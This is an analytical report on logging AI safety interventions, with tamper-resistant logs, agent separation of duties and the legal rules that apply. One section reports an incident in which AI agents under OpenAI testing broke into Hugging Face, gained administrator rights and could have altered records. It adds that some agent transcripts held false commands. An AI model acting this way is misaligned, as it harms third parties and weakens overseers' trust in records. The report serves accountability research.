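The log by Bindschaedler and colleagues added a median delay of 48 microseconds per entry, mostly for hashing. The 99th percentile was about 30 milliseconds because the log signs a checkpoint at every hundredth entry. They expect a real system to submit the checkpoint in the background. Most of their test events were artificial, and only 38 came from real coding agents, so the figures give a rough idea of how long hashing takes but little evidence of how the log would perform in a busy public service.

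### Who can write to the log

Separation of duties means that no one person or program can both take a sensitive action and approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this to AI agents by dividing the work between four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor regularly checks the log for unresolved items. The agent can't write to the log, the gate or the policy file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has also called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

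The same rule should apply to people. Whoever lowered the threshold to 0.80 shouldn't be able to edit change record C-118, and the hospital's reviewer shouldn't be able to delete a reversal that later looks unwise. Either can add a correction as a new entry. This is harder in a small organisation where one administrator has every password, which is another reason to send checkpoints outside.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns log protection to the organisation that deploys an agent. In the pharmacist's case, though, the hospital can protect only its own entries. The score and the threshold are in the provider's log, so the provider needs its own separation of duties.

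A log can also lose entries without any dishonesty. When Jing ran requests one at a time, the log recorded every stage of every action. When several programs wrote to it at once, it lost records silently:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66 percent |
| 4 | 21.93 percent |
| 8 | 31.32 percent |

Some surviving lines were also damaged, and the software skipped them without warning. Jing fixed the losses by letting only one program write at a time and waiting for each entry to reach the disk. The system then lost nothing in five repeated tests with up to eight programs, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. A provider that tests its log only under light traffic could easily miss this fault, and the missing entries would be from its busiest hours.

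A growing log can also slow the safety check if the system has to search the log before acting. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find the newest entry and 676 to find the oldest. Reading from the end of the file reduced these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. An appeal usually concerns an older entry, so a provider should also index its log by request identifier.

### The danger of keeping the log

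A complete log of the ward assistant would contain patients' details and staff members' confidential questions. Surapani and colleagues warn that logs this complete become high-value targets. A log of safety interventions is also dangerous because it collects the hazardous text that the detectors were meant to stop. If an output check cuts off instructions for making a nerve agent halfway through, the log may still contain the first half. Requests that scored just below the threshold are sensitive too, since a thief could study them to learn which wording gets past the detector.

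Giving outsiders copies of the log creates more places it can be stolen from. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, disclosed that attackers could in principle have accessed some sensitive model outputs it held, though it believes they didn't. In a separate lapse, one of its researchers put an app online whose login check failed silently, and someone stole a key to METR's account for public models.

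The table compares five ways to reduce the danger and what each costs someone who later appeals.

| Method | Protection | Cost to a later appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes sensitive details from the stored text | The reviewer may lose the facts that justified the question |
| Encryption with later key deletion | Makes the text permanently unreadable once the key is gone | None until then; afterwards nobody can judge the question |
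| Separate content store | Keeps the text out of the widely shared log | The appeal may fail if the store loses the text |
| Role-based access | Limits who can read the text | The reviewer may have to wait for permission |
| Zero-retention contract | Leaves no text with the provider | The hospital has to supply its own copy |

Redaction can remove context needed to judge an intervention. Software that removes every mention of a patient might delete "My patient has prescriptions for both", the sentence that made the pharmacist's question legitimate. The provider also can't repeat the original check on the redacted text, because the detector may score it differently.

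Deleting text from a hash chain would break the chain, which is another reason to keep the question in a separate store and only its hash in the log. If the hospital later deletes the question, the chain remains valid and still records that an intervention took place.

Hashing alone doesn't hide short or predictable values. If the log contained a plain hash of the user number 5518, anyone could hash every number up to 9999 and find the match in moments. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret.

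Encryption can limit which log entries an auditor can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a different key for each entry, so an auditor who is investigating three events gets three keys and can't read the rest. The software derives these keys from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. Deleting the key to the pharmacist's entry therefore doesn't erase her question, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key, but anyone with the master secret can recreate the batch key too. A separate random key for each entry would make deletion simpler, but the operator would have to manage many more keys.

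Role-based access doesn't remove any text from the log, so the roles have to be narrow. A hospital manager can count blocks without reading the questions, and a reviewer who reads questions one at a time doesn't need permission to export them in bulk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which includes a checklist for hiring systems, raises the question of who can read, query or export the logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging access to exported records, which would help trace a leak.

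Under a zero-retention contract, the provider could reasonably doubt that the hospital's copy of the question is the original. The contract should therefore allow the provider to keep a hash of the question, so that it can check the copy without storing the text. For hazardous answers, it is better for the provider to keep the stopped text in a restricted store and give the hospital only a description and a hash.

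### What outside investigators received from OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices examining records of the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the two sets of records its investigators received. One was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators reported that these were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of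 1,196, which overlapped with the first.

The investigators checked the transcripts against the message records by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and an unknown share ended early.

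The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators had to estimate them and test their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB could follow the car's decisions to a tenth of a second.

METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered the records, though it considered a significant alteration unlikely. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a group of machines that ran the storage software, and OpenAI didn't copy the message store until 20 July. Signed checkpoints held outside OpenAI could have shown whether anyone had altered the earlier messages. They wouldn't have exposed commands that were false from the start, and over 7 percent of the transcripts contained some of these. The false commands that METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

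There was also so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of it, and one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation covered. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits that, in some decisions about the text, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

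Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong disputed whether the investigation was independent. One argued that OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators back, and called for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. The criticism of the terms is fair, although OpenAI did invite the team back twice and supplied more records when asked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. METR didn't see that report before publication, so its own work doesn't confirm OpenAI's account.

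The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. The hospital needs only an auditor who can choose which blocks to examine and see exact times for each one. It should agree on this access when it signs the contract, since a provider has less reason to grant it after a complaint.

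## What laws and standards require of these logs

No current law clearly entitles a hospital to the score and threshold behind each blocked question, so a hospital that wants them will have to negotiate for them. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs from some AI systems, but it lets providers decide most of what the logs contain. New US state laws cover disasters and company policies. Financial markets and automated cars have had more exact rules on automatic stops for years, and lawmakers could use those rules as a guide to what to require of safety detectors.

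### Article 12 and its three purposes

Article 12 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the purposes that the recorded events have to serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
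- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the operator monitor the system in use

The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* define a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the ward assistant were a high-risk system, lowering its threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 probably wouldn't qualify, provided the initial assessment had allowed for thresholds in that range. Lowering it to 0.40 might qualify if that blocked most drug questions.

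It is less clear whether the pharmacist's block belongs in the log. One wrong block could put a patient at risk if the pharmacist relied on the assistant to catch a dangerous drug combination, and a series of wrong blocks would make a stronger case for logging. But Article 12 doesn't mention detectors, scores or thresholds, so the provider has to decide which events are relevant. One provider might record every score and another only crashes, and both could argue that they comply.

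The evidence for the threshold may belong in the technical documentation. Recital 71, an explanatory passage that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* reproduces, treats logs and technical documentation as two parts of the same record. The documentation should describe the system's limitations and how the provider tested it. A regulator with both could compare the block at 0.83 with the tests behind the 0.80 threshold, but the hospital would normally get only the instructions for use.

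Article 12 is specific about only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Its log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so this log identifies the reviewers, which many logs of AI systems don't. Face recognition systems usually compute a similarity score and report a match above a threshold, much as a safety detector does, but the log doesn't have to include the score. An investigator could learn that two officers confirmed a match without knowing whether it had barely crossed the threshold. The list also leaves out searches that almost produced a match, which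 an investigator would need to judge the threshold.

### Keeping the log and acting on it

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) imposes the same minimum on operators. A provider that kept logs for only six months could delete the pharmacist's entry of 14 September 2026 in mid-March 2027. She would have plenty of time to appeal, but a committee that reviewed blocks once a year would find that half of the entries had been deleted.

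Both duties cover only the logs an organisation controls. The hospital would have to keep its record of who asked the question, and the provider would have to keep its record of the score, but neither article requires the provider to send the score to the hospital. Under Article 21, a regulator can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons, but an operator has no equivalent right.

Article 13 is more helpful to operators because it requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how operators can collect, store and interpret the logs. If the provider's log showed only a score of 0.83, the hospital could reasonably argue that the instructions should explain what the score does and doesn't mean. Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to requiring readable scores, but it applies only to scores the provider chose to log.

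Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As appropriate to the system, they must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. A block is harder to override than an answer. A pharmacist can ignore a dose that looks wrong, but if the system blocks her question, ignoring the block doesn't get her an answer. To reverse the block, the hospital needs a way to release the question.

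*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out that even a well-structured log can only help show that oversight took place, not prove it alone. A hospital that keeps a perfect log but assigns nobody to read it would still have a problem under Article 14.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, including data from operators. A good monitoring plan would track whether the rate of reversed blocks is rising. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

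A wrong block could cause a serious incident, such as a patient dying because staff couldn't get a warning in time. The pharmacist's case is far below that level, because she checked a reference book and nobody was hurt. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If detector version 4.2 were part of a serious incident, overwriting it with a new version could break this rule. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate medical device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.

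### The postponed dates

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| Why the system is high-risk | Logging and oversight duties start |
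|---|---|
| Its use is listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| It is part of a product under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. These systems generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so some older products may go without the required logs for years.

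The Omnibus moves machines out of the full high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must copy the main high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, along with the duties to keep logs, monitor products and report incidents. These should apply by 2 August 2028. Similar logging duties would therefore apply to a factory robot with an AI safety stop, but under a different law.

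The delay happened because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready, according to a recital quoted in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. The paper also notes that the delay lets someone ask for an explanation of a decision that no one yet has to log, because the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is slightly unclear, because they aren't in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, simply gives the two new dates for the obligations on high-risk systems. Most companies will probably assume those dates cover Articles 72 and 73 too, although a cautious provider would start collecting monitoring data earlier.

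### Which safety filters the AI Act covers

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, so the same detector can be covered in one product and not in another. A detector that blocks answers in a tool for ranking job applicants is part of a high-risk system, but the same detector in a general chatbot usually isn't, because general conversation isn't a listed use. The intended purpose is the one shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a user asking the chatbot to rank applicants doesn't by itself make it high-risk.

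A filter can also be high-risk in its own right if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. One example would be a detector that stops an AI agent from sending a dangerous command to a water treatment plant. A recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a detector that only looks for intruders on the plant's network probably wouldn't count.

The ward assistant is a borderline case. Answering questions about drugs isn't a listed use in Annex III, but the assistant could be high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device. In Snitem and Philips France (2017), the CJEU ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The case concerned an older law, but its reasoning fits an assistant that reads the patient's chart and warns that two prescriptions interact. A searchable reference book would be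 much less likely to qualify as a medical device.

Even then, the assistant would be high-risk only if an outside body had to assess it before sale, as is the case for most software that informs treatment decisions. Whether Article 12 applies could therefore depend on whether the assistant is a declared reference tool or a last check before giving a drug. A provider that advertises the assistant as a way to catch dangerous prescriptions will find it hard to argue later that it sold only a reference tool.

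A company that builds such a device on someone else's language model may not have the detector's scores. Article 25 generally requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The device maker could use this agreement to obtain the detector's scores, threshold and version, and should do so before designing its log.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including tracking and reporting serious incidents. The developer of a general chatbot has these duties if its model is powerful enough, but they don't require it to keep a record of each blocked request for its customers.

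### Two unfinished standards

Since Article 12 gives little detail, much will depend on two technical standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for all kinds of AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard written to support Article 12. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the law and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some of the international text part of the draft's requirements.

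Neither was finished in June 2026, when Smith was writing. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September, although *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, already gives it the date 2026. It may be published soon, but a provider shouldn't claim to follow the published version yet.

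The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives an expected publication date of 30 May 2027, only six months before the first logging duties start. Following a standard gives a company no legal advantage until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Regulators then presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. Before a standard is cited, the European Commission has to check that it reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

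To save time, the European standards bodies can skip the final vote on a draft standard if the comment stage goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any comments would then wait for the next version, so a hospital group that asked for mandatory thresholds might wait a whole edition for an answer. The process can still produce standards. In June 2026 the same bodies approved one on quality management, the first under the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

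Authorised distributors such as iTeh Standards sell the full drafts and publish free samples. The sample of prEN 18229-1 lists five general classes of event. The table gives an invented example of each from the ward, on the assumption that the assistant is high-risk. The full draft may classify these examples differently.

| Event class in prEN 18229-1 | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations that can be relevant to AI systems presenting a risk | The detector times out and a request for help with a poisoning gets through |
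| Other hazardous situations that can affect health, safety or fundamental rights | The detector blocks urgent questions about drug interactions |
| Potential substantial modifications | The provider replaces the detector with one trained for a different purpose |
| Post-market monitoring | Reviewers reverse more blocks than they did last month |
| Support for the operator's monitoring | The hospital's blocks double in a week |

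Remote biometric identification has its own clause, which follows the items in Article 12.

Two definitions in the sample could help cover safety interventions. The draft defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a detector's failure to return a score when it should have could count as one. It also defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, well enough to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Doing that for the pharmacist's block would probably require knowing the detector's version and threshold. This is an inference from the definition, however, and a provider could disagree.

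The draft may also require providers to keep logs for longer than six months. Under its table of traceability levels, if any harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, liver damage from two drugs might come to light nine months after the question, when the entry would already be gone from a six-month log.

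The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, focuses more on how to build a log. It groups logging triggers under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Normal operation includes user requests and their outcomes, software errors and potential attacks. Automated monitoring includes unusual inputs and model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. The draft lists a time, a source, an event code, the main data and a severity level as fields an entry can include. It gives a user override as an example of an event and "threshold violations" as an example of what can trigger an entry.

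That example is about when to write an entry, so it doesn't show that the entry must contain the threshold. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the draft's clause on required and recommended information. The summary lists error codes, severity, retries, fallback mechanisms, messages to users, times and component identifiers. These would cover the failed checks and fallback models described earlier quite well. VDE doesn't mention a score or a threshold, although the final text could differ from both the 2025 draft and VDE's summary.

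A provider that followed the international draft would also have to explain and justify, in its technical documentation, how it decides which events to log. In a dispute, an auditor could then ask to see why the provider logs only blocks, for example, and not near misses. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing the choice. A provider could start logging scores just below the threshold after its first few months of appeals.

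### California, New York and Illinois

The US states that have acted so far have focused on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

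An incident report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These fields suit a disaster, but they lack the details needed to record a single block. The pharmacist's question would fall far short of the definition of an incident. Even a month of wrong blocks at every hospital in California probably wouldn't meet it, unless they contributed to a catastrophe.

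Under SB 53, a developer that removes sensitive details from a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, explain the removal. A provider that wanted to keep thresholds secret could voluntarily do the same, keeping them on file for regulators and telling operators why they are withheld.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. The short deadline makes good logs more important, because a company has little time to work out which detector failed. The Act doesn't require a log entry for each intervention.

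Illinois's SB 315 adds audits of frontier developers from 2028. These audits cover a company's compliance as a whole, so they don't give operators a record of individual interventions either. An auditor checking whether a company's safeguards worked could ask for a sample of detector decisions with their scores, though nothing guarantees that one will.

### Kill functions and order records in trading

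Algorithmic trading firms use software that acts faster than anyone can watch it. In the EU, the main rules for these firms are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls kill functionality. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Otherwise, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program.

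RTS 6 also requires automatic checks that block orders before they leave the firm if their price is outside set limits or their value or volume is too large. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. This is close to what the pharmacist needs, and it shows that a system can have both strict automatic limits and a way to override them.

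For every material change to its trading software, a firm must record what changed, when it changed, who made the change and who approved it. The provider's change record C-118 would include most of this information. High-frequency trading firms must also keep accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations, for five years. Regulators can ask for these records and for the limits that apply to a firm's algorithms.

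In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that connect to exchanges. The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under this rule. A broker's controls must prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject orders that seem erroneous because of their price or size. The rule doesn't explicitly require a kill function, but a broker needs some way to stop orders to comply. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Separate SEC rules require brokers to record the terms, account and relevant times of each customer order, and to keep that record for three years even if the order is never executed.

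A trading record doesn't need a score because the quantity that triggers the block is usually part of the order. If a firm blocks orders above €1 million and stops one for €1.2 million, anyone with the order and the limit can see that the block followed the rule. The text of the pharmacist's question doesn't include the detector's score of 0.83. Only the detector can produce that score, and the provider may retire the detector. To make records of safety interventions as easy to check as trading records, lawmakers would have to require the score as well as the text.

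### What an automated car must store

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and control their speed while the driver isn't driving. Each car must have a data storage system that records a fixed list of events. They include:

- switching the system on
- switching it off, and whether the driver used a button, the steering wheel or a pedal
- a request for the driver to take over, and the reason for it
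- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in lane, which the car starts if the driver doesn't respond
- a collision or a severe failure

For each event, the car must store what happened, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to the second. The software version running at the time must also be identifiable. The storage system must resist tampering and survive a crash. When it is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, subject to national rules on keeping the data.

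In this format, an entry for the ward assistant would look like "Block; poisoning; detector 4.2; 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC". This is more information than a hospital gets from a typical refusal. The reason and software version would let the hospital distinguish the effects of a new detector from those of a change in its staff's questions. But the entry doesn't include the score, and the version number wouldn't show a threshold change from 0.85 to 0.80 if the provider made it in the settings without releasing new software.

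The Tempe crash also shows the limits of such a short record. Uber's test car wasn't subject to this regulation, but if it had stored only these events, investigators might have learned when an emergency manoeuvre began but wouldn't have seen the classification switch between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Times recorded to the second would also have made it hard to recognise the one-second delay before the car reacted.

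A short record is useful for routine work because every manufacturer has to store the same events, so an investigator knows what to ask for before opening the car's records. The AI Act has no such list for most high-risk systems. A rule for safety detectors could combine a fixed list of events with the score and the threshold in force, two numbers that would fit in a few bytes.

### The rules compared

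The table gives the position in October 2026. "Neither" means that the rule doesn't expressly require a detector's score or its threshold.

| Rule | Event | Required fields | Retention | Reader | Score and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12, most high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring | No fixed list | At least six months | Provider and operator for the logs each controls; regulators on request | Neither |
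| AI Act, Article 12, remote biometric identification | Each use and match | Start and end, database, matching input, people who verified it | At least six months | As above | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | A report of the incident | No separate period for logs | Market surveillance authority | Neither |
| prEN 18229-1, draft | Five general classes, plus biometric identification | Depend on the provider's analysis of hazards | Longer if harm is irreversible | Provider, operator and regulators | Neither in the free sample |
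| ISO/IEC 24970, draft | Triggers from operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | Times, components, errors, retries and fallbacks, according to VDE | Long term only where law or regulation requires it | Set by the organisation's access rules | Neither in VDE's summary |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, reasons it qualifies, description, internal use | Five years for the full text of redacted documents | Office of Emergency Services | Neither |
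| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | An incident report within 72 hours | None for single interventions | State regulator | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit, from 2028 | None for single interventions | None for single interventions | Auditor | Neither |
| EU trading rules, RTS 6 | Orders, cancellations and software changes | Time, order details, responsible trader or algorithm; author and approver of changes | Five years for high-frequency orders | Financial regulator | Order size and price serve as the score; limits on request |
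| US trading rules | Customer orders, executed or not | Terms, account and times | Three years | SEC and industry regulators | Order size and price serve as the score; written description of controls |
| UN Regulation 157 | Activation, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, collision, failure | Event, reason, date, time, software version | Until newer data overwrites it | Investigators and others under national law | Neither |
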